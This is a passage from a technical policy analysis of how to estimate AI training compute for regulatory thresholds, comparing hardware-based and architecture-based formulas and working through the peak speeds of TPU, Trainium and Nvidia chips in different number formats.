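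Following this rule literally would be impractical for the largest clusters. Erben and colleagues write that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some hardware fails about every half hour, so a 90-day run could have more than 4,000 periods. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips in use and for utilization.

When a run uses several types of chip, the guidelines set H to the average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. For example, if a run uses 60,000 chips with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and 40,000 with a peak of 500 trillion FLOP/s, H is 800 trillion FLOP/s.

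This works if all the chips have the same utilization, but different designs often don't. Suppose the faster chips run at 30% of their peak and the slower ones at 60%. Each chip then averages 300 trillion FLOP/s. But if the developer also averages utilization by the number of chips, it gets 42%. Its estimate is then 42% of 800 trillion, or 336 trillion, which is 12% too high. A developer such as Anthropic, which uses Trainium, TPUs and GPUs, can avoid this by calculating each type separately and adding the results. That also works when different chips run for different lengths of time.

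### How closely the two approaches agree

Erben and colleagues compared both approaches for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression between them had an R² of 0.897, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The high R² shows that models with a high estimate under one approach tend to have a high estimate under the other, but the two estimates can still differ. R² could be 1 even if one approach always gave exactly twice the other's result.

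The average difference is more useful for judging a threshold. If one approach gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other gives 1.4 times as much, only the second result exceeds the European threshold.

For some models, the two estimates probably differ by much more. Erben and colleagues also write that the two approaches differ by at most a factor of two, citing Epoch AI's guide, which compared only a few models and found differences of up to a factor of 1.7. The newer figures are hard to reconcile with that limit. If each difference is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, an average of 1.4 with no difference above 2 allows a standard deviation of at most about 0.5. The reported standard deviation is larger, so the estimates for at least one of the 23 models must differ by more than a factor of two.

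Model H suggests how the two methods can give different results. For a model with 1 billion parameters to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the architecture-based formula requires about 110 trillion training tokens. The largest token count in the guidelines' other examples is 36 trillion, which would give about a third of the compute. The chips may have run well below 50% utilization, or the reported hours may include work that the formula misses, such as running a larger model whose outputs the smaller one learned from.

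Close agreement can also be misleading, because developers often calculate utilization from the architecture. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak throughput. For a dense model trained on short texts, this is:

U = (6 · P · D) / (N · L · H)

Putting this U into the hardware-based formula cancels N, L and H and leaves 6 · P · D, so the two estimates match exactly, whatever the developer enters for the chip's peak throughput. If the developer enters twice the true figure, the calculated utilization halves and the total stays the same. Comparing the two estimates is a real check only if U comes from somewhere else, such as measurements on the chips or results from similar runs.

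### The proposal to average both estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the average of the two with the threshold. The main text of their report uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the estimates' product. This mean differs from both estimates by the same factor, which is about 1.18 when one estimate is 1.4 times the other.

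The report's annex, which contains the proposed guidance for developers, uses the harmonic mean instead. This is twice the product of the two estimates divided by their sum. It is lower than the geometric mean unless the estimates are equal. The annex doesn't explain the change, which may be unintentional.

The two means are usually close, but the choice between them can still determine whether a model is over the threshold. With estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24. If the estimates differ by a factor of ten, the geometric mean is about 74% higher than the harmonic mean.

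Averaging the two estimates makes sense when nobody knows which is better. It makes less sense when one contains an error that somebody could find and correct, such as using all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Averaging also can't correct an error that both estimates share, such as leaving out reinforcement learning.

The duty to report both figures is probably the more valuable part of the proposal, because a large gap between them gives the regulator a reason to ask for the inputs. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, but a test that loose could miss errors that matter near a threshold.

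The Commission did not adopt dual reporting. Its guidelines let providers choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

### Which approach suits custom chips

The architecture-based approach avoids the main difficulty with custom chips because it uses no chip data. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP whether it trains on TPUs, Trainium or Nvidia GPUs, so a developer that moves a run from one type of chip to another doesn't need to change the calculation. Developers can also make the estimate before training starts, without predicting utilization.

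However, developers often treat model size and the amount of training data as trade secrets. Total training compute reveals much less. For example, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could also come from training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

The architecture-based approach is harder to apply to complicated training methods, because the developer needs a separate calculation for each kind of computation. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

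The hardware-based approach includes all of this automatically, as long as the work runs on chips whose use the developer can track. It can't easily separate different kinds of work on the same chip, which is a problem if a law counts only some of them. It also misses work on other companies' hardware, such as generating training data with a rented model.

Epoch AI prefers a different approach from Erben and colleagues, largely because the two have different users in mind. Epoch AI mostly estimates from published information, so it prefers the architecture-based approach when a developer has disclosed enough about the model. With the hardware-based approach, it would usually have to guess the utilization, and for Google models it may also have to assume that the company used that year's generation of TPU. Erben and colleagues are advising a regulator that can request records from the developer.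 They prefer the hardware-based approach because it is simple, works for any training method and keeps the details of the model confidential.

The recommendation applies less strongly to custom chips. If the developer designed the chips and runs the data center, as Google does, it may supply all four inputs itself, so the regulator has more reason to ask for the architecture-based estimate as well, even though that estimate requires more sensitive information.

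## Where peak speed figures for custom chips come from

In the hardware-based formula, H is the peak throughput of one chip. Designers calculate this figure from the chip's clock speed and number of arithmetic units rather than measuring it. Anyone who knows the design can repeat the calculation, which is one of the few checks an outsider can make for a custom accelerator.

### Calculating a peak from the design

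Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which combines large tables of numbers by multiplying and adding. TPUs do this in matrix units, which are square grids of multipliers. A grid of 128 by 128 has 16,384 multipliers, and in every clock cycle each one can multiply two numbers and add a third. That counts as two operations, so the unit performs 32,768 operations per cycle. The peak of the whole chip is:

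H = matrix units × multipliers per unit × 2 × clock speed

TPU v4 has two cores with four matrix units each and a clock speed of 1.05 GHz, or 1.05 billion cycles per second. These inputs come from Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, a paper by the chip's designers at Google. They give:

2 × 4 × (128 × 128) × 2 × (1.05 × 10^9) ≈ 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s

This matches the published peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s. TPU v5p has the same number of matrix units of the same size, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a review of five generations of training chips. *Roofline and scaling practice*, a set of exercises on TPUs, gives the v5p's clock speed as about 1.75 GHz. At that speed, the same calculation gives 459 trillion FLOP/s, which also matches the published peak.

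The formula leaves out the smaller vector units, which handle work other than matrix multiplication. In TPU v4, these contain 4,096 arithmetic units. If each performs one operation per cycle, they would add about 4 trillion FLOP/s, less than 2% of the chip's peak.

Repeating the calculation can expose mistakes. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists 140 trillion FLOP/s for TPU v3. That chip has four matrix units and runs at 940 MHz, which gives 123 trillion, the figure in both of Google's papers, so the textbook's number is about 14% too high.

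Peak speeds for the two most recent TPU generations with customer documentation are harder to check. Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* documentation describes a chip with one core and two 256 by 256 matrix units, and gives a 16-bit peak of 918 trillion FLOP/s. To reach that peak with two units, the clock would have to run at 3.5 GHz, twice as fast as v5p's. Four units at 1.75 GHz would give almost exactly 918 trillion, so the documentation probably gives the correct peak but the wrong number of units.

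The peak speeds of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, are harder to explain. Google's 2026 paper lists four matrix units per chip, each working as a 256 by 256 grid in BF16 and a 512 by 512 grid in FP8. The published peaks are 2,307 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 4,614 trillion in FP8. With four units, the clock would have to run at 4.4 GHz to reach the BF16 peak but only 2.2 GHz to reach the FP8 peak. A 2.2 GHz clock would fit both figures if the chip has eight BF16 grids, and the paper may have listed four because it counted only those in one core.

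Before Google published that paper, the chip-analysis site XPU.pub inferred a clock speed of 1.1 GHz. At that speed, eight grids of 512 by 512 would match the FP8 peak, but eight BF16 grids of 256 by 256 would reach only half the published BF16 peak. Estimates of Ironwood's clock speed therefore range from 1.1 to 4.4 GHz, depending on how one reads the design, so the formula can't confirm the chip's peak.

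The peak speed of Amazon's Trainium3 can be checked by working backward from published figures. The chip's documentation gives a clock speed of 2.4 GHz for the matrix engine and a peak of 315 trillion FLOP/s per core in 8-bit arithmetic. That works out to about 65,536 multiplications per cycle, the number a 256-by-256 grid would perform. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, the engine takes in four times as many numbers per cycle in the 8-bit format as in BF16, which would put the whole chip's BF16 speed at 629 trillion FLOP/s. AWS's BF16 figure is 671 trillion, about 7% higher. The engine may run slightly faster in BF16, or one of the published inputs may be imprecise.

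A match between the calculated and published peaks is also limited evidence, because the figures may not be independent. Google supplied both the peak and the inputs for TPU v4, and someone may have calculated the rounded 1.75 GHz for v5p by dividing its known peak by the number of multipliers. Checking a peak against the formula is a good way to catch copying errors and mislabeled units, but it wouldn't reveal that a designer had misreported the clock speed.

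### Which sources to trust

The maker's technical documentation is the best place to start, because programmers rely on it and it normally states the number format. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* page gives BF16 and FP8 peaks per chip for three generations. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* page is more detailed and lists dense and sparse peaks separately. However, documentation can lag behind a chip's announcement, because cloud companies document a chip for customers when they are ready to rent it out. For example, Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* covers TPU v5p, v6e and Ironwood, but not the eighth-generation chips that Google described in April 2026.

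Engineering papers are the best source for the chip design behind a peak speed figure, but they often appear years after the chip and can have gaps. Google's 2026 review gives no clock speeds and omits v6e, which Google's engineers classify as mainly an inference chip.

Conference talks come sooner but tend to give totals for many chips rather than per-chip figures. In slides for one talk, the TPU architect Norm Jouppi described v5p only as a pod, Google's term for a large group of directly connected TPUs. The pod had 8,960 chips and "4+ ExaFLOP", which means at least 446 trillion FLOP/s per chip. This lower limit is useful, but it is 3% below the documented figure.

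Peak speeds listed for rented machines also have to be divided by the number of chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* gives 20.8 petaflops in FP8 for a machine with 16 Trainium2 chips. A petaflop here is 1,000 trillion operations per second, so each chip has a peak of 1,300 trillion.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long companies' systems take to train standard models. In the results that Google's engineers analyzed in 2023, TPU v4 trained the language model BERT 1.15 times as fast as the same number of Nvidia A100s, even though the A100's peak is 13% higher. It was also more than four times as fast as a chip from the British company Graphcore with a peak only 9% lower. Training times depend on the whole system, so they are a poor guide to peak throughput. They can set a lower limit on the peak, since a chip can't perform more operations than its peak allows,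 but only if the number of operations in the benchmark is known.

Launch announcements appear early and usually give the highest figure. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives 2.52 petaflops of FP8 for each Trainium3 chip. A developer that trains in BF16 needs the much lower BF16 figure in the technical documentation.

Analysts and trade publications can help fill gaps in the maker's figures, provided they mark their own guesses. The Next Platform's *With "Ironwood" TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* prints its estimates in a different color in its table of TPU generations. StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* combines INT8 and FP8 in one table row and lists 918 trillion operations per second for TPU v5p. That is correct for INT8, but Google's FP8 figure for the chip is 459 trillion, no faster than BF16,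 because Ironwood was the first training TPU with hardware support for FP8. Anyone who used the table for an FP8 run on v5p would get twice the correct peak.

Compiled datasets are convenient, but they don't add independent evidence. Epoch AI takes peak speeds from hardware documentation, so a match between its database and Google's documentation shows only that Epoch AI copied the figure correctly.

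### Peaks of recent chips

The table gives each chip's peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second. Some figures are a published total divided by the number of chips. Those for the Nvidia GB200 use the totals for a rack of 72 in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. The figures for TPU 8t and 8i, Google's eighth generation, come from Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, and from a pod total in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* documentation confirms the v5p figures in BF16 and FP8. A dash means that the sources in the last column give no dense figure for that format.

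| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | FP4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 459 | 459 | 918 | – | Google Cloud; INT8 from How To Scale Your Model |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 918 | 1,836 | – | Google Cloud; INT8 from Google Cloud |
| Ironwood (TPU7x) | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | – | Google Cloud; Jouppi and colleagues |
| TPU 8t | – | – | – | 12,600 | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| TPU 8i | – | 10,100 | – | 10,100 | Gupta and Mugazambi; FP8 from a pod total in heise online |
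| Trainium2 | 632 | 1,299 | – | – | BF16 from a per-core figure by AWS; FP8 from Epoch AI |
| Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | – | 2,517 | AWS |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | – | 10,000 | Rack totals in Tom's Hardware |

The Trainium2 figures are slightly inconsistent. AWS gives 79 trillion FLOP/s per core in BF16 and 158 trillion in FP8. The chip has eight cores, so its FP8 peak would be 1,264 trillion, about 3% below the figure for the whole chip. The BF16 figure in the table may be too low by a similar amount.

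Readers can only infer TPU 8t's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8). Gupta and Mugazambi write that native FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix units. If they mean double the FP8 throughput, the FP8 peak is about 6,300 trillion FLOP/s.

The two figures for TPU 8i are harder to interpret. Google's engineers give 10.1 petaflops in FP4. According to heise online, a pod of 1,152 chips reaches 11.6 exaflops in FP8, which also works out to 10.1 petaflops per chip. Both figures could be right, since Trainium3 is equally fast in both formats. Otherwise, one of the sources has the wrong format, and the FP8 peak might be only half as high.

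Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page also lists a TPU 8i Max, with double the compute of TPU 8i, as coming soon.

### Cores, chips, racks and pods

Many of the largest errors come from multiplying a peak speed by the wrong number of units. A modern accelerator package often contains several pieces of silicon, called dies. Each GB200 package in the table has two processor dies, so a rack has 72 packages but 144 dies. Multiplying the package's peak by the number of dies would give twice the rack's actual peak.

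Ironwood also has two dies. Google's software shows them to the programmer as two separate devices, whereas it shows a TPU v4 or v5p as one. If a training log lists 8,192 Ironwood devices, the run therefore used 4,096 chips. Their combined FP8 peak is 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Applying the per-chip figure to every device would double this to 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Published figures can contain mistakes. The Tom's Hardware table gives 83.2 petaflops in FP8 for Amazon's larger Trainium2 machine and lists 48 chip packages, which comes to 1,733 trillion FLOP/s per chip. But 83.2 petaflops is exactly four times the total that AWS gives for 16 chips, so the machine must have 64 chips with a peak of 1,300 trillion FLOP/s each.

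A pod's total peak speed may also include spare chips. A TPU 8i pod has room for 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at once. The pod total of 11.6 exaflops is consistent with counting all 1,152, so dividing it by 1,024 would overstate each chip's peak speed by 12%.

A single job may not be able to use a whole pod. A TPU v5p pod has 8,960 chips, but the largest job Google Cloud can schedule uses 6,144. This limit applies to Google's customers, so outsiders can't infer much from it about Google's own runs. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several complete v5p pods in more than one data center, according to its 2026 paper.

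### Dense and sparse peaks

A "sparse" peak counts the multiplications by zero that a chip skips as well as the operations it performs. Ordinary training does not use the skipping feature, so H should normally be the dense peak.

The gap between dense and sparse peaks is unusually large on Trainium3. Its BF16 peak is 671 trillion FLOP/s dense and 2,517 trillion sparse. Its dense FP8 peak is also 2,517 trillion, so a reader who finds that figure without a label can't tell which peak it is. Using it for an ordinary BF16 run would overstate the compute by a factor of 3.75.

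The BF16 row in Tom's Hardware's table is headed "dense", but it gives only the sparse total for Trainium2. The word "sparse" appears in brackets after the number and is easy to lose when copying the table into a spreadsheet.

TPU v4 does not raise this problem because it has no sparse mode, as Lockwood notes in a summary of the chip.

### Headline figures in the smallest format

Chips usually work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, so companies tend to advertise the speed in the smallest format they support. At the launch of Ironwood, Google claimed that a pod of 9,216 chips had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* points out that Google's 42.5 exaflops are in FP8, while El Capitan's 1.7 are in FP64, which uses eight times as many bits per number.

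With the eighth generation, the advertised format shrank again, to 4 bits (FP4). Gupta and Mugazambi also give a total of more than 1,700 exaflops for a network of over 134,000 TPU 8t chips, without naming a format. That is about 12.7 petaflops per chip, so the total must also be for FP4.

At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Google presented a total of 121 exaflops per pod in the FP4 format. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds that not all functions suit FP4 and that the chip also has to handle training in a mixture of formats. Estimating the compute of a mixed-format run therefore also requires peak speeds for the other formats, which the FP4 figure doesn't provide.

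A missing peak speed can be estimated by halving the known peak each time the number of bits doubles, but this doesn't work for every chip. It works for the GB200 in all three floating-point formats and for Ironwood between FP8 and BF16. It fails twice on Trainium3, where FP4 is no faster than FP8, and BF16 has only about a quarter of the FP8 speed instead of half. If TPU 8t follows the usual pattern, its BF16 peak is about 3,150 trillion FLOP/s, but its designers could have chosen a different ratio.

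### Clock speeds under load

A chip that performs the maximum number of operations in every cycle uses a lot of power. It may have to slow its clock to stay within its power limits, and then it can't reach the published peak even on an ideal workload.

Nvidia's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100 assumes a "boost" clock of 1,410 MHz. Google's engineers ran the BERT benchmark on the chip and found that it averaged 1,280 MHz, because Nvidia's software was limiting the chip's power use. At that speed, the peak would be 283 trillion FLOP/s. If the average were 1,243 MHz, the peak would be 275 trillion, the same as TPU v4's.

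According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia and AMD generally let the clock speed vary with power and temperature, then calculate the peak from the highest speed the chip can reach, even if only briefly. Patel and colleagues argue that Google had less reason to inflate its figures because for years it built TPUs mainly for its own use. They add that Google accepts lower performance in exchange for chips that fail less often.

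This argument about incentives is reasonable, but Google's incentives have changed. It now sells TPUs to outside companies and compares them with rival hardware at launch events, so a peak speed figure for a TPU from 2026 deserves less trust than one from 2021.

An overstated peak doesn't make a compute estimate wrong as long as the utilization figure is based on the same peak. An A100 that averages 125 trillion FLOP/s during training is using 40% of its official peak, or 44% of the 283 trillion FLOP/s it can reach at the measured clock speed. Multiplying the official peak by 44% would make the estimate 10% too high.

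### Chips in use before their specifications are public

Google put TPU v4 into production in 2020, but its designers did not publish their detailed paper on the chip until 2023. They explained in the paper that Google traditionally writes such papers after a chip is already running in its data centers. Outsiders cannot be certain even of the production date, because Google's 2026 review lists the chip under 2021.

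An outsider estimating the compute of a Google model from that period might have assumed it trained on TPU v3. For the same number of chips, hours and utilization, the estimate would have been too low by a factor of 2.2, the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds.

Patel and colleagues write that Google used to announce a TPU only when it was already deploying the next one, and now announces each one as production increases. This shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, and an announcement may not give the speed in the number format that matters. Parts of a design can stay secret for longer. TPUs have contained a separate processor called the SparseCore since v2 in 2017, but Google first disclosed it in the 2023 paper. It handles the large lookup tables in recommendation systems and takes up about 5% of the chip, so leaving it out made little difference to peak figures, though outsiders had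 no way to know that at the time.

### Testing a peak

An engineer can check how close a chip can get to its peak speed by timing it while it only multiplies large matrices. This test avoids most of the delays of real training, such as waiting for other chips.

Patel and colleagues report such tests for chips that anyone can buy. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, reached about 80% of their peak. Their Blackwell successors, such as the GB200, reached between 70% and 80%, and AMD's MI300 series reached between 50% and 70%. They also warn that some tests use matrices full of zeros. A chip needs less power to multiply zeros, so it can keep a higher clock speed than it would with real data.

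Nvidia can't prevent tests like these, even by its rivals. Google's engineers, for example, used A100s in Microsoft's cloud to measure their power use.

Matrix tests of TPUs published by outsiders are much harder to find. The closest substitute is a 2023 report by Google engineers that a large language model trained at an average of about 60% of TPU v4's peak speed. Training is slower than a pure matrix test, so the chip must be able to sustain at least that much, but the report doesn't show how much more it could do.

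The missing measurement affects comparisons between chips. Ironwood's stated peak FP8 speed is about 8% lower than a GB200's. If a GB200 can sustain 75% of its peak, an Ironwood chip would match it by sustaining 81% of its own.

Customers can now test this. Google Cloud's documentation for Ironwood directs users to a small benchmark program for the chip, and Anthropic has agreed to buy or rent about a million of the chips, so at least one company besides Google has the means and a strong reason to check. However, a cloud customer may keep its results private, and outsiders cannot test a chip that only its designer uses.

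## How number formats affect the count

Each operation counts once toward a model's training compute, whether the chip performs it on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The number format still matters for hardware-based estimates, because they all start from the chip's peak speed, which depends on the format. The peak speed in the estimate must be the one for the format used to calculate utilization.

### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

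A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, but a chip can fetch twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers from memory in the same time. It also needs less circuitry to multiply 8-bit numbers, because binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper, where two eight-digit numbers require 64 single-digit products and two four-digit numbers only 16. Designers can use the space they save for more multipliers.

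When numbers use fewer bits, the circuits that multiply them shrink much more than other circuits, such as those that add up the results, so speed doesn't rise as fast as the multipliers shrink. Erben and colleagues say that speed typically doubles each time the number of bits is halved, although TPU v5p and Trainium3 don't follow that pattern.

Developers who train a model in a small number format still use larger formats for some steps. Each training step changes a parameter by a tiny amount, and if the chip stored the parameter in 8 bits, rounding would often erase the change. In mixed-precision training, the chip keeps a more precise copy of the parameters and converts them to the small format for the matrix multiplications. It usually adds up the products in a larger format. Erben and colleagues consider the remaining steps negligible, so the hardware-based formula should use the chip's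 peak for the format of the matrix multiplications. In 2025, they described 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least among developers that publish their methods, and FP8 as promising.

Some runs also split the matrix multiplications between formats. Suppose a developer using Ironwood performs 80% of these operations in FP8 and 20% in BF16. Each BF16 operation takes twice as long, so BF16 takes up a third of the time at peak speed. The combined peak is about 3,850 trillion operations per second. An 80–20 weighted average of the two peaks would give about 4,150 trillion, which is 8% too high.

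### Counting every operation equally

Under the European Commission's guidelines, all operations count equally, "independently of floating-point precision", whichever method the provider uses. Erben and colleagues had proposed the same rule. California's SB 53 does not weight operations by format either.

Under this rule, an architecture-based estimate doesn't require knowing the number format. In the hardware-based formula, peak throughput times utilization is the speed the chip achieved. Suppose 15,000 Ironwood chips train in FP8 for 60 days and each averages 923 trillion operations per second. That is 20% of the chip's FP8 peak or 40% of its BF16 peak, and either pair gives the correct total of 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying the FP8 peak by 40% would double the total to 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the Californian threshold, while multiplying the BF16 peak by 20% would halve it to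 3.6 × 10^25.

### Google's INT8 training run

This mistake is easy to make with Google's own figures. *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023) describes a demonstration on 50,944 TPU v5e chips. The cluster's peak was about 10 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and 20 exa-operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic ("exa" means 10^18). Google trained language models on it in BF16 and in INT8, and reached 5.32 exa-operations per second in INT8.

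Google calculated this speed from the model's architecture and the time each training step took. It then used effective model FLOP utilization, which divides the achieved speed by the chip's 16-bit peak even when much of the work is in INT8. The result can therefore exceed 100%. The INT8 run's 5.32 exa-operations per second is about 53% of the 16-bit peak but 26.5% of the 8-bit peak.

If the cluster had kept up this speed for 30 days, the four possible combinations would give these totals:

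| Peak in the formula | Utilization in the formula | Total after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 53% | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 26.5% | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 53% | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit | 26.5% | 6.9 × 10^24 |

The first two rows are correct, and the last is low enough to put the run below the European threshold by mistake.

An outsider could also err by assuming that utilization stays the same when a developer changes format. INT8 doubled the chip's peak, but Anantharaman reports that it made training steps only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. A run that used 50% of the peak in BF16 would use 30% to 35% in INT8. An estimate that still assumed 50% would be 43% to 67% too high.

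Results for FP8 on Nvidia chips are similar. Google Cloud reports that FP8 training on its Nvidia-based A3 Mega machines improved effective utilization by up to 55% over BF16. If utilization is again measured against the 16-bit peak, FP8 made training at most 1.55 times as fast, even though it doubles the chips' peak speed.

### Integer operations in the laws

The EU's Article 51(2) refers only to floating-point operations, while the American order and SB 53 also cover integer operations. On a literal reading of the EU rule, a provider could leave most of an INT8 run like this one out of its total.

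This gap matters more for Google's older TPUs than for recent Nvidia chips. On TPU v5p and v6e, INT8 doubles peak throughput but FP8 doesn't, so developers who want faster 8-bit training have to use integers. The Next Platform associates INT8 on TPUs before Ironwood with inference and BF16 with training, but Google used INT8 for training in its demonstration. An outsider therefore can't be sure that a model was trained on these chips in BF16. Ironwood's faster FP8 gives developers less reason to train in integers.

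A provider would have trouble arguing that INT8 operations don't count because they use integers. The AI Act's definition covers any mathematical operation "involving" floating-point numbers, and INT8 training repeatedly converts floating-point numbers to integers and back. The Commission also expects providers to account for all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and its architecture-based formula gives the same total for INT8 as for BF16. However, the equal-counting rule refers only to floating-point precision, so it doesn't settle whether INT8 operations count.

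Heim and Koessler recommend that the AI Act refer simply to "operations". They write that most training now uses floating-point arithmetic but that this could change, and that the broader term would also match the American order more closely. Their proposal would include operations that are not floating-point, without changing the total for a model trained in BF16 or FP8.

### Weighting operations by their bits

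American export rules treat formats differently. They rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets one of its control limits at 4,800, which a chip reaches at 600 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs or 300 trillion with 16-bit inputs. If a chip's rating differs between formats, the highest one counts. The rule uses dense speeds and explicitly includes TPUs.

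The table applies this formula to the peak speeds in the previous section. A dash means the section gives no peak for that format.

| Chip | BF16 | 8-bit | FP4 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 7,344 | 7,344 (INT8) | – | 7,344 |
| Ironwood | 36,912 | 36,912 (FP8) | – | 36,912 |
| Trainium3 | 10,736 | 20,136 (FP8) | 10,068 | 20,136 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still uses the measure. It allows case-by-case review of some exports to China and Macau if the chip is rated below 21,000 and meets other conditions, including a limit on memory bandwidth.

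A training threshold could weight each operation by its bit width. If a 16-bit operation counted as one, an 8-bit operation would count as half and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 FP8 operations would then count as 7.5 × 10^25 and fall below California's threshold.

Weighting operations by format size would keep the total closer to the amount of hardware a developer used. The same chips can perform up to twice as many operations per day in FP8 as in BF16, for about the same money. Without weighting, switching to smaller formats pushes more runs over a fixed threshold, even if developers don't buy more chips.

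But export rules measure chip performance, and a training threshold is supposed to indicate a model's capabilities, so the relevant question is how much an operation in each format contributes to those capabilities. Erben and colleagues write that models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in capability when the format changes. If they are right, weighting operations by bits would undercount low-precision training, and a developer could halve its reported total by moving from BF16 to FP8 with little loss of capability.

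Their evidence for this is weak. They cite no experiment, and their example compares 32-bit with 16-bit training, which doesn't show that 8-bit operations are equally useful, let alone 4-bit ones.

Google's INT8 results give some support for this at 8 bits. Anantharaman reports a gap in how well the models learned compared with BF16. He doesn't give its size, but says it is smaller than the usual loss from training in BF16 and converting the finished model to INT8. An INT8 operation therefore seems to be worth somewhat less than a BF16 operation. Counting it as half would be justified only if the gap were large, and converting finished models to INT8 would hardly be common practice if it usually caused such a large loss.

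Counting operations equally is more doubtful at 4 bits, because the rounding is much coarser. Even Google's TPU 8t, whose headline speed is in FP4, has to handle training that mixes formats. If FP4 operations contribute much less than BF16 operations, equal counting will bring some less capable models over the threshold. For an initial filter, that error is less serious than missing a capable model, which weighting by bits would risk.

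### When several formats share a chip

Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak throughput for the smallest format when a chip runs several jobs in different formats at once. Their example is a GPU that trains one model in FP16 while running another in FP8. Monitoring software can't measure each job's utilization separately, so it can't show how much of the chip's activity is in each format. Using the FP8 peak for all of the activity avoids an underestimate but may cause an overestimate.

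They expect such cases to be rare in the largest training runs, since the jobs would compete for memory. Reinforcement learning could create similar cases if a developer generates rollouts in FP8 on the same chips that train the model in BF16. If the two kinds of work take turns, or run on separate chips, the developer can calculate the compute for each from its own peak throughput and add the results.

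The size of the possible overestimate depends on the chip. For BF16 work, using the FP8 peak doubles the estimate on Ironwood and multiplies it by 3.75 on Trainium3, while using the FP4 peak on Nvidia's GB200 quadruples it. These errors far exceed the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines, so the shortcut makes sense only when a developer can't separate the work by format. It also isn't meant for ordinary mixed-precision training, where one job uses several formats and the developer knows which one the matrix multiplications use.

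### Very small formats and the BitNet coefficient

Using only one or two bits per parameter can change the arithmetic a chip performs. In BitNet, a language model design, each parameter takes only a few possible values, such as +1 and −1. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a number's sign, so the chip can replace most multiplications with additions and subtractions.

Erben and colleagues suggest this could reduce the 6 in the architecture-based formula to as little as 0.16. At 0.16, the estimate for a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would fall from 1.2 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^23.

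However, the 0.16 comes from energy use. A footnote to their report compares the energy for the arithmetic of a 30-billion-parameter model in two designs. The conventional 16-bit version uses 7.66 picojoules (5.21 for multiplication and 2.45 for addition), about 38 times BitNet's 0.20, and 6 divided by 38 is about 0.16.

An operation that uses less energy is still one operation. If BitNet eliminated every multiplication in training but kept every addition, the count would fall by half and the coefficient would drop from 6 to 3. Reaching 0.16 would require eliminating most of the additions too. The footnote also describes its formula as an estimate of inference compute, although the coefficient of 6 applies to training.

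The coefficient also conflicts with the rest of their advice. They recommend counting the operations that such a model actually performs and weighting them all equally, regardless of precision. A developer training a model like BitNet should follow that advice and ignore the 0.16.

### The cluster test for Ironwood

The number format makes a larger difference to the test for computing clusters in the revoked American order. That test set a limit of 10^20 operations per second at theoretical maximum speed but did not name a format.

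At Ironwood's peak speeds, the number of chips needed to reach the limit is:

- **In FP8:** 10^20 / (4.614 × 10^15) ≈ 21,700 chips
- **In BF16:** 10^20 / (2.307 × 10^15) ≈ 43,300 chips

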